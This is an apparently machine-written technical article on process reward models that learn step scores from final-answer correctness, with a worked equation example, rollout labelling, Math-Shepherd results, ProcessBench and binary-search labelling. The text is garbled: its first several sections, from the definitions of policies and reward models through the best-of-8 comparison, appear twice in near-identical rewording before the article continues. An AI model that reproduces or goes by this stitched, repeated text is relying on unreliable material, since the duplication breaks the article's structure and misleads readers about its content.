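# Process reward models trained on final-answer correctness, and the limits they inherit from outcome supervision

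## What reward models for reasoning score, and where the hybrids fit

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually to a mathematical problem. Some learn from solutions that people have marked line by line. Others learn from final answers alone. A program compares each solution's final answer with the known one, and the developers convert the results into a training signal for the steps. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) calls these outcome-driven process reward models, or O-PRMs. They are appealing because a program can check an answer in a fraction of a second, while marking each line of an Olympiad solution takes a trained mathematician. However, a right answer is rather weak evidence that any particular step is correct.

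### Policies and the models that score them

A language model solves a problem by writing out steps that lead to an answer, and researchers split the text into these steps, usually at blank lines. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, the model that writes the solution is called the policy. Its output is partly random, so two runs on the same problem can take different steps and reach different answers. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a prefix to a final answer.

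A reward model scores the policy's outputs, and developers use the scores in two ways. In best-of-N, they sample N solutions from the policy and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to train the policy, making high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable, so a systematic error in the reward model can become a bias in the policy.

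An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict a solution's outcome label, which marks the whole solution right or wrong based on a check of its final answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The "verifiers" in that paper made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), but they predicted only whether the solution would reach the correct final answer. The name ORM dates from 2022.

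Suppose a solution has n steps, and write cₜ for the prefix that ends with step t. Let p(cₜ) be the number between 0 and 1 that the reward model puts out after reading cₜ, and let z be the outcome label, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the scale of steps instead of tokens, the ORM's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

ORM loss = −(1/n) Σₜ [ z log p(cₜ) + (1 − z) log(1 − p(cₜ)) ]

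This is the cross-entropy, which is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. Simpler ORMs make a single prediction for the whole solution.

A process reward model, or PRM, learns to score each step. Its training data carry a step label yₜ, a mark or number attached to step t, and its usual loss is

PRM loss = −(1/n) Σₜ [ yₜ log p(cₜ) + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − p(cₜ)) ]

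The formulas differ only in the label. An ORM is trained on the same label z at every position, while a PRM is trained on a label yₜ that can change from step to step. What the PRM learns therefore depends on where yₜ comes from and what it means.

### An equation with two errors that cancel

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) shows a seven-step attempt by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to find all values of x that satisfy x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The only solution is 5, since √1 + 4 = 5. The paper also gives the attempt's scores from two PRMs. One is trained with the cross-entropy loss above, and the other, the paper's own PQM, learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other.

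| Step | What the solution writes | Comment | Cross-entropy PRM | PQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | sound | 0.916 | 0.424 |
| 2 | (x − 4)² = (√(11 − 2x))² | sound | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| 3 | x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | sound | 0.848 | 0.482 |
| 4 | x² − 8x + 5 = 2x | loses a minus sign | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 5 | x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | follows from step 4 | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| 6 | (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | wrong factorisation | 0.489 | 0.002 |
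| 7 | "5 and 1" | wrong answer | 0.399 | 0.001 |

Step 4 should read x² − 8x + 5 = −2x, which gives x² − 6x + 5 = 0 and then (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0. Llama dropped the minus sign, got x² − 10x + 5 = 0, and wrongly factorised that as (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0, so the two errors cancelled. The attempt still failed because 1 does not satisfy the original equation (√9 + 4 is 7).

A variant changes only the last step, which now tests both candidates, rejects 1 and answers 5. This variant, the running example from here on, is a spurious solution, meaning that it reaches the right final answer through flawed reasoning. Substituting 5 into the equation proves that 5 works, but the problem asks for all values, and the claim that there are no others depends on a false factorisation.

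Best-of-N requires one score per solution, and that score depends heavily on how the step scores are combined. Li and Li use the lowest step score, which is 0.399 for the cross-entropy PRM on Llama's original attempt. Multiplying the seven step scores gives about 0.05, and averaging them gives 0.68. The ORM score for the finished attempt in the same comparison was 0.475.

### Correct, promising, and promising for an ideal solver

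A step score could measure any of three quantities. The first is correctness, which is a property of the text. A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. This definition still needs a convention, because people can disagree about whether step 5 of the example, which is good algebra performed on a bad equation, is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the prefix, which is flawed once it contains an error and stays flawed however the solution continues. By that convention, the prefixes ending at steps 1 to 3 are sound and the rest are flawed, including the one that ends in the right answer.

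Value, by contrast, belongs to a text and a policy together. It is the probability that a given policy, continuing from a given prefix, reaches the right answer. The prefix that ends at step 3 is perfectly sound, yet its value for a weak policy that drops the minus sign nine times in ten might be 0.1, and for a careful one 0.95. (These two figures are illustrations, not measurements.)

Flawed prefixes have value too. A policy that continues faithfully from x² − 10x + 5 = 0 gets the roots 5 ± 2√5, finds that neither satisfies the original equation, and may go back and fix the sign. A less careful policy may factorise wrongly and reach 5 by luck. After step 6 the prefix contains two errors, but the equation it ends with is the right one, so any policy that tests its candidates will almost certainly answer 5. For such a policy, the wrong factorisation at step 6 raises the prefix's value without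 making the prefix any more correct. PQM's score of 0.002 there fits the flawed reasoning but greatly underestimates that policy's chance of success.

A step's value depends on the policy, so a paper that scores steps by value must specify one or more policies. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward from earlier work that combines a step's value under the policy being trained with the improvement the step brings under a separate reference policy.

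Li and Li try to avoid this dependence by defining their target as value under an ideal policy. They assume that this policy is far more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one after a sound prefix, and that it reaches the right answer more easily from a sound prefix than from a flawed one. From these assumptions they derive a ranking in which value rises with each successive correct step and falls with each successive wrong one, with a wide gap between the two groups. In the limit where the ideal policy never errs from a sound prefix and never recovers from a flawed one, value coincides with correctness, because every correct step has value 1 and every wrong step has value 0.

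Value under an ideal solver matches correctness only if the solver continues correct work perfectly but never recovers from an error. A solver that could reread its own work and fix it would reach 5 from every prefix in the table, so every prefix would have a value of 1. A PRM that learned these values perfectly could not distinguish wrong steps from correct ones.

Actual models fall somewhere in between. Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a stand-in for the ideal policy and sampled 32 continuations from every step of 256 solutions, each more than six steps long. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. These shares are far from 1 and 0, but they differ enough to make value a usable hint about correctness for this model on these problems.

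*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes the distinction with separate symbols for the validity of each step, the final result, and the probability of success under a policy. It also describes a class of tasks in which the final result equals the product of the step validity marks, so it is 1 only if every step is valid. Mathematics graded by final answers is not in this class. The running example contains an invalid step, which makes the product 0, but its result is 1 because the final answer is correct.

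### Two definitions of a process reward model

Researchers use the term PRM for both models of correctness and models of value, often without saying which they mean. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a PRM should score the correctness of the current step, and that a model estimating the chance of later success should be called a value model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also use the term for correctness, and acknowledge in a footnote that others use it for value. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, use it for value, defining the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. They do so because a PRM that guides a search has to score a partial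 solution before the rest is written.

Either definition is workable, but confusion starts when a model learns value and its users read the output as correctness. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes that confusion measurable. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a model must name the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. Looking only for the earliest error avoids the argument about steps like step 5. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics labeled the solutions, and a solution was included only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which excluded about 30% of the material.

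The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones. A model that never reports an error scores 100% on the sound solutions and 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is zero. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a chosen threshold. In the table above, the correct answer is step 4. At a threshold of 0.5, the cross-entropy PRM would pick step 6, two steps late. PQM would pick step 1, even though its score drops sharply at step 4, because its scores for sound steps are also below 0.5. For one family of PRMs with such uncalibrated scores, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the benchmark's GSM8K subset.

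Spurious solutions like the running example are common in this material. The annotators found an error in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

Zhang and colleagues then in effect tested whether the choice between value and correctness matters. They trained PRMs on step labels from different sources and compared them on best-of-8, where only the final answer counts, and on ProcessBench. The three label sources ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The PRM trained on labels from rollouts, which measure value, averaged 65.9% accuracy on best-of-8 and had an F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench. With labels from a language model that judged each step of the same solutions, the figures were 65.3% and 46.5, and with human labels they were 64.9% and 56.5.

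I would not rely on the best-of-8 column, because its highest and lowest scores differ by one point and taking the most frequent of the eight answers beat them all, at 66.2%. The ProcessBench column is more reliable, although the human labels covered a different, smaller set of solutions. The comparison between rollouts and the language-model judge uses the same solutions, and the gap there is six points.

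## What reward models for reasoning score, and where the hybrids fit

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a worked solution to a problem, usually a mathematical one, and scores each step. Some of these models learn from solutions that people have marked line by line. Others learn from final answers alone. A program compares each solution's final answer with the known one, and developers convert the results into a training signal for the steps. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) named this second kind outcome-driven process reward models, or O-PRMs. They are appealing because a program can check an answer in a fraction of a second, while marking each line of an Olympiad solution takes a trained mathematician. However, a correct final answer is rather weak evidence about whether any particular step is correct.

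### Policies and the models that score them

A language model solves a problem by writing text that leads to an answer, and researchers split this text into steps, most often at blank lines. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, the model that writes the text is called the policy. Its output is partly random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different steps and different answers. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a prefix to a final answer.

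A reward model assigns a numerical score to the policy's output, and developers use that score in two ways. In best-of-N, they sample N solutions from the policy and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they use the score to train the policy, making high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable. This training can build the reward model's systematic errors into the policy.

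An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict a solution's outcome label, which marks the whole solution right or wrong based on a check of its final answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to the paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The "verifiers" in that paper made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), but they only had to predict whether the solution was right. The name ORM came later, in 2022.

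Suppose a solution has n steps, and write cₜ for the prefix that ends with step t. Let p(cₜ) be the number between 0 and 1 that the reward model puts out after reading cₜ, and let z be the outcome label, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the scale of steps instead of tokens, the ORM's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

ORM loss = −(1/n) Σₜ [ z log p(cₜ) + (1 − z) log(1 − p(cₜ)) ]

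This is the cross-entropy, which is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as the model becomes confidently wrong. Simpler ORMs make a single prediction for the whole solution.

A process reward model, or PRM, learns to score each step. Its training data carry a step label yₜ, a mark or number attached to step t, and its usual loss is

PRM loss = −(1/n) Σₜ [ yₜ log p(cₜ) + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − p(cₜ)) ]

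The formulas differ only in their targets, since an ORM uses the same target z at every position and a PRM uses a target yₜ that can change from step to step. What the PRM learns to score therefore depends on where yₜ comes from and what it means.

### An equation with two errors that cancel

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) shows the scores two PRMs gave to a seven-step solution attempt by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The problem was to find all values of x that satisfy x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The only solution is 5, which gives √1 + 4 = 5. One PRM uses the cross-entropy loss above. The other, the paper's own PQM, learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other.

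| Step | What the solution writes | Comment | Cross-entropy PRM | PQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | sound | 0.916 | 0.424 |
| 2 | (x − 4)² = (√(11 − 2x))² | sound | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| 3 | x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | sound | 0.848 | 0.482 |
| 4 | x² − 8x + 5 = 2x | loses a minus sign | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 5 | x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | follows from step 4 | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| 6 | (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | wrong factorisation | 0.489 | 0.002 |
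| 7 | "5 and 1" | wrong answer | 0.399 | 0.001 |

Step 4 should read x² − 8x + 5 = −2x, which gives x² − 6x + 5 = 0 and then (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0. Llama dropped the minus sign, got x² − 10x + 5 = 0, and wrongly factorised that as (x − 5)(x − 1), so the two errors cancelled. The attempt still failed because 1 does not satisfy the original equation (√9 + 4 is 7, not 1).

A variant of this solution changes only the last step, which now tests both candidates, rejects 1 and answers 5. This variant, the running example from here on, is a spurious solution, meaning that it reaches the right final answer through flawed reasoning. Substituting 5 into the equation proves that 5 works, but the problem asks for all values, and the claim that there are no others rests on a false factorisation.

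Best-of-N needs one score per solution, and how the step scores are combined matters a lot. Li and Li use the lowest step score, which is 0.399 for the cross-entropy PRM on Llama's original attempt. Multiplying the seven step scores gives about 0.05, and averaging them gives 0.68. The ORM in the same comparison scored the finished attempt at 0.475.

### Correctness, value, and value for an ideal solver

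Correctness is a property of the text. A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. People can disagree about whether step 5 of the example is correct, because it applies valid algebra to a wrong equation, so a convention is needed. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the prefix, which is flawed once it contains an error, however the solution continues. By this convention, the prefixes ending at steps 1 to 3 are sound and the rest are flawed, including the one that ends in the right answer.

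The value of a prefix is the probability that a given policy, continuing from it, reaches the right answer, so it depends on the policy as well as the text. The prefix that ends at step 3 is sound, but its value might be 0.1 for a weak policy that drops the minus sign nine times in ten, and 0.95 for a careful policy.

Flawed prefixes have value too. A policy that continues correctly from x² − 10x + 5 = 0 gets the roots 5 ± 2√5, finds that neither satisfies the original equation, and may go back and fix the sign. A less careful policy may factorise wrongly and reach 5 by luck. After step 6 the prefix contains two errors, but it ends on the right equation, so any policy that tests its candidates will almost certainly answer 5. For such a policy, the wrong factorisation raises the value of the prefix without making it any more correct. PQM's score of 0.002 after that step accurately reflects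 the flawed reasoning but greatly underestimates the policy's chance of success.

Scoring steps by value requires specifying a policy, and some methods use more than one. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward from earlier work that combines a step's value under the policy being trained with the improvement the step brings under a separate reference policy.

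Li and Li instead target value under an ideal policy. They assume that, from a correct prefix, such a policy is far more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one, and that it reaches the right answer more easily from a correct prefix than from a flawed one. They derive a ranking in which value rises with each successive correct step, falls with each successive wrong step, and is much higher for correct steps than for wrong ones. In the limit where the ideal policy never errs from a correct prefix and never recovers from a flawed one, every correct step has value 1 and every wrong step has value 0, so value and correctness coincide.

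A prefix's value under an ideal solver matches its correctness only if the solver completes correct prefixes without error and never recovers from a mistake already in the prefix. A solver that could reread its work and fix mistakes would reach 5 from every prefix in the table, so every prefix would have a value of 1. The scores of a PRM that learned this value perfectly would carry no information about which steps were wrong.

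Actual models fall in between. Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a proxy for the ideal policy and sampled 32 continuations from every step of 256 solutions, each more than six steps long. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. For this model on these problems, value gives a usable indication of whether a step is correct, though the figures are far from 1 and 0.

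*The Critical Horizon* (2026) uses separate symbols for the validity of each step, the final result, and the probability of success under a policy. It also describes tasks that succeed only if every step is valid, so the final result equals the product of the validity marks. Mathematics graded by its answers is not in this class, because a solution with an invalid step can still reach the correct answer, as in the running example, where the product is 0 and the result is 1.

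### Two definitions of a process reward model

The literature uses the term PRM both for models of correctness and for models of value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and calls a model that estimates the chance of later success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also uses PRM to mean a model of correctness, but notes in a footnote that other authors mean value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the value sense, and defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. This definition fits the way people use PRMs during a search, where the model has to judge unfinished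 solutions.

Either definition works, but confusion arises when a model learns value and its users read its output as correctness. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding errors, can measure the resulting damage. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a model must identify the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. Looking only for the earliest error avoids the argument about steps like step 5. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics supplied the reference verdicts. A solution was included only if three annotators agreed, out of at most five, and the whole selection process removed about 30% of the material.

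The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A model that never flags an error has 100% accuracy on the sound solutions, 0% on the flawed ones, and an F1 of zero. A PRM's answer is the first step that scores below a chosen threshold. In the table above, the right answer is step 4. At a threshold of 0.5, the cross-entropy PRM would flag step 6, two steps late. PQM would flag step 1, even though its score drops sharply at step 4, because its scores for sound steps are also below 0.5. For one family of PRMs that score steps on their own scale, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of the benchmark.

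Spurious solutions like the running example are common in this material. The annotators found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers and in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on step labels from different sources and tested them on best-of-8, where only the final answer counts, and on ProcessBench. The PRMs ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The PRM trained on labels from rollouts, which measure value, had an average best-of-8 accuracy of 65.9% and a ProcessBench F1 of 40.1. The PRM trained on a language model's judgments of each step in the same solutions scored 65.3% and 46.5, and the one trained on human labels scored 64.9% and 56.5.

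The best-of-8 figures deserve little weight, because only one point separates the highest from the lowest, and taking the most frequent of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than any of them. The ProcessBench figures are more reliable, although the human labels covered a different and smaller set of solutions. The comparison between rollouts and the language-model judge uses the same solutions for both, and the gap is six points. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) later reports a similar pattern in its ProcessBench comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, achieved the strongest overall result, while a PRM that learned from pseudo-labels scored very low.

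### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a flawed step or solution labeled or scored as correct, and a false negative is a sound one labeled or scored as incorrect. Both terms refer to correctness. If a PRM gives a sound prefix 0.1 because the policy usually makes mistakes after it, the score may be exactly right as an estimate of value, but it is a false negative when read as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

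The running example and Llama's original attempt have the same first six steps, but those steps get opposite labels because of what happens in the seventh. The ORM loss copies each solution's outcome label onto all of its steps. The running example's outcome label is 1, which is a false positive for the solution as a whole, and copying it makes steps 4 and 6 false positives as well. Llama's attempt is correctly labeled 0, but copying that label makes steps 1 to 3 false negatives.

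### The O-PRM and the charge against it

An O-PRM is a PRM whose step-level training signal comes from final-answer correctness. In Appendix B.2 of their paper, Besta and colleagues have in mind a recipe in which a completer model writes rollouts from a given step, often within a tree search, and the developers combine the right-or-wrong results into a label for that step. Both PRMs in the table are O-PRMs of this kind, since Li and Li trained them on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset whose step labels come from rollouts.

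In the same appendix, Besta and colleagues argue that O-PRMs approximate rewards for steps but remain tied to outcomes, and so inherit many limitations of ORMs, including susceptibility to false negatives and false positives, and over-reliance on the final answer. They grant that combining many simulations reduces the variance of the labels, and they mention a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues that outcome signals in mathematics can approximate step labels under certain conditions. The appendix includes no measurements to support the claim that O-PRMs inherit these limitations.

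The charge looks plausible for the running example, but it applies more to false positives than to false negatives. Rollouts from step 3 by a capable completer would mostly reach 5, so an O-PRM can avoid the false negatives that an ORM's copied labels produce in Llama's failed attempt. The false positive at step 4 is harder to avoid, because the same completer will sometimes restore the lost sign, and those rollouts then count in favour of the step that dropped it. A better completer can therefore reduce false negatives while increasing false positives.

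The name O-PRM is also a little awkward. Besta and colleagues distinguish reward models, which predict the immediate reward for a step, from value models, which also account for future rewards. By that distinction, a label from rollouts that run to the end of the solution is a value. The "process" in O-PRM means that the model scores individual steps, not necessarily that the scores measure whether those steps are correct.

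### Border cases

An ORM read mid-solution is very close to an O-PRM. Suppose many training solutions share a prefix, and a share q of them end in the right answer. If the ORM outputs p at that prefix, its average loss there is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)], which is smallest at p = q. With unlimited data, an ORM would therefore output the value of each prefix under the policy that wrote the training solutions. An O-PRM has the same target if its labels are the shares of successful rollouts from that policy. But long prefixes seldom recur, so an ORM typically gets a single 0 or 1 for each, whereas the dataset that Li and colleagues use has 16 rollouts per prefix. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classifies a model as a PRM if its loss uses a label for each reasoning step, even if those labels come from rollouts. Under that rule, an ORM read mid-solution is still an ORM.

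A PRM trained on human step labels is not an O-PRM, because the annotators judge the steps themselves. Final answers can still influence human labels. In ProcessBench, for example, the annotators could see the reference solutions, and the team discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong answer but no error the annotators could find.

A PRM that learns from a language model's judgements falls outside the definition for the same reason. Automatic labelling alone does not make a PRM an O-PRM. For example, the PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues learns from a language model's own probabilities and uses neither step labels nor final answers. The method of Zhang and colleagues is a hybrid. They kept a solution for training only if a language-model judge, which reads the steps, and rollouts, which are scored by their final answers, agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data.

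A weighted sum of a final-answer reward and a step reward is also not an O-PRM, although people often call it a hybrid, a term with no settled meaning in this field. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for data pipelines that mix human and automatic labelling, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for rewards that combine correctness with step quality. It is more useful to classify methods by the stage at which they combine outcome and step signals.

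In rollout labelling they meet in the label. The completer's results become step labels, and an ordinary PRM loss does the rest.

The two can also be combined in the training loss. Jia and colleagues create no step labels. Their model gives every prefix a probability of being flawed, a formula pools these probabilities into one prediction for the solution, and the loss compares that prediction with the outcome label. This is also an O-PRM by the definition above, though it does not follow the rollout recipe. A model trained this way can end up behaving like an ORM. When Jia and colleagues pooled by taking the maximum, the model soon made meaningful predictions only at the last prefix, which contains the whole solution and is enough by itself to determine the label.

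In a weighted sum they meet in the reward, after any reward model has finished its training. *StructReward* (2026), a method for problems with images, uses a stricter relative of the plain sum:

R = 0.10 · format + 0.25 · answer + 0.75 · answer · steps · (1 + 0.15 · consistency)

Here "steps" measures overlap with reference steps, and "consistency" checks that the last result agrees with the stated answer. Because "answer" multiplies the step term, a solution with a wrong answer can earn only the format credit. Llama's attempt would get no credit for its three sound steps. A plain sum would credit them, but the step and answer terms could then reward conflicting behavior. If a developer takes the step term from an O-PRM, the final answer counts twice, once directly and once through the step scores.

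## Step labels from repeated completions

Rollout labelling is the usual way to turn final answers into step labels. It is also called Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a probability by random sampling. Nobody has to read the steps, but the estimate still depends on the final answer, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the version that most later papers start from.

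### The procedure, with eight rollouts per step

The method needs problems with known answers. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program cuts every solution into steps. A second model, the completer, receives the problem and the first step and writes N rollouts. It does the same from the first two steps, the first three, and so on to the end. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the known answer.

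If K of the N rollouts from a prefix reach the right answer, the last step of that prefix gets one of two labels:

soft label = K/N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, otherwise 0

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) represents each rollout's result as 1 or 0, so the soft label is the mean of the results and the hard label is their maximum. The soft label estimates the prefix's value under the completer, while the hard label shows only whether any rollout reached the correct answer. Extra rollouts can therefore change a hard label from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.

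The PRM then trains on these labels with the cross-entropy loss given earlier. Wang and colleagues chose hard labels because they could then use standard language-model training software, with one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential", and train the PRM to predict the right token after each step. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. *SCAN* (2025), a later paper on noise in these labels, objects that this measures value instead of correctness.

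For example, Llama made a sign error when solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The counts below are invented, but the low counts after the error are consistent with the shares under 0.15 that Li and Li measured after wrong steps.

| Prefix ends at step | Actual state of the prefix | Rollouts that answer 5 (of 8) | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | sound | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
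| 3 | sound | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | flawed (lost minus sign) | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | flawed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | flawed (wrong factorisation) | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | flawed, answers "5 and 1" | none needed | 0 | 0 |

After step 4, one rollout in eight restores the missing sign and reaches the correct answer. That single success gives the step a hard label of 1, while the soft label of 1/8 at least indicates an error. Neither label marks step 6 as wrong, because its error cancels the first one.

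The running example gets the same labels except in the last row, where its label is 1.

Labeling the steps takes 48 rollouts, eight from each of six prefixes, on top of the one call that produced the solution. An outcome label needs only that one call. Rollouts from the early prefixes take the most compute because the completer has to write nearly the whole solution each time.

### Math-Shepherd as a verifier and as a reward

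Wang and colleagues built their training data by sampling 15 solutions per training problem from each of their models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and removing duplicates. The completer, an open mathematics model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight rollouts per step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *From Static to Dynamic* that solutions in the dataset average six to seven steps, so the labels took roughly 20 million rollouts.

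The first test was best-of-256, with each solution scored by its lowest step score. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three sets of samples. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. "Weighted vote" adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Generator | Test | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd PRM | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by PRM |
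|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beats the ORM in every row, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH500, where the smallest gap is eight or nine problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that step scores help less on GSM8K because its solutions are short. Selection improved with more candidates when the PRM had 70 billion parameters, but got worse with 7-billion-parameter reward models. Using a small reward model to score a large generator's solutions gave worse results than plain voting.

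The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small, bounded updates. The PRM gives the policy a reward after every step, whereas an ORM gives it only one, at the end of a solution.

| Policy | Test | Before | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
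| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

These accuracies are for a single answer per problem. Mistral-7B gained 6.2 points on GSM8K, 3.9 from the ORM alone and another 2.3 from the step rewards. On MATH, it gained 2.7 points from the ORM and another 1.7 from the step rewards. In all four rows, most of the improvement was available from final answers without step labels.

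Wang and colleagues think their original PRM was too weak to supervise the stronger Mistral-7B policy they had trained with it. When they sampled 256 solutions per MATH500 problem from that policy, majority voting got 42.3% right and best-of-256 with the PRM only 41.1%. Majority voting weighted by the PRM still scored higher than either, at 43.5%.

On MATH, the Math-Shepherd PRM did better than one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. Wang and colleagues give two reasons: the human annotators had marked solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test, and the Math-Shepherd dataset was four times as large. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that rollouts label steps better than people do.

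### What the 86% covers

Wang and colleagues checked the labels directly against 160 steps from GSM8K training problems that they had labeled by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With a 13-billion-parameter completer, the figure was 85.0%. An older method, which compares the numbers in a step with those in reference solutions, agreed 75.0% of the time. The hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false positives.

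This shows that rollouts can label steps in grade-school problems fairly well under favourable conditions. With 160 steps, the margin of error is about five points either way. The labels that trained the PRM were probably less accurate than those in this check, because they came from a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts. In the same check, larger completers gave better labels, and hard labels had begun to get worse before the number of rollouts reached eight. None of the 160 steps came from MATH, which is much harder and supplied more than half of the training solutions.

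Wang and colleagues also found that LLaMA2-70B's labels matched the human ones much less closely when they trained it on GSM8K without the questions behind the 160 steps. They concluded that a completer should see the questions beforehand. That is feasible for a fixed training set, but it means the 86% would not carry over to new problems.

Soft labels, by contrast, moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Even so, PRMs trained on soft and hard labels were about equally good at picking solutions.

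### Binary search for the first error

Once a solution contains an error, it is flawed from then on, so a developer could label its steps by finding the first error without testing every prefix. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, which finds this error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs k rollouts from the halfway point. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the remaining stretch in this way until a single step is left. For a solution of M steps, this takes about k log₂ M rollouts instead of kM.

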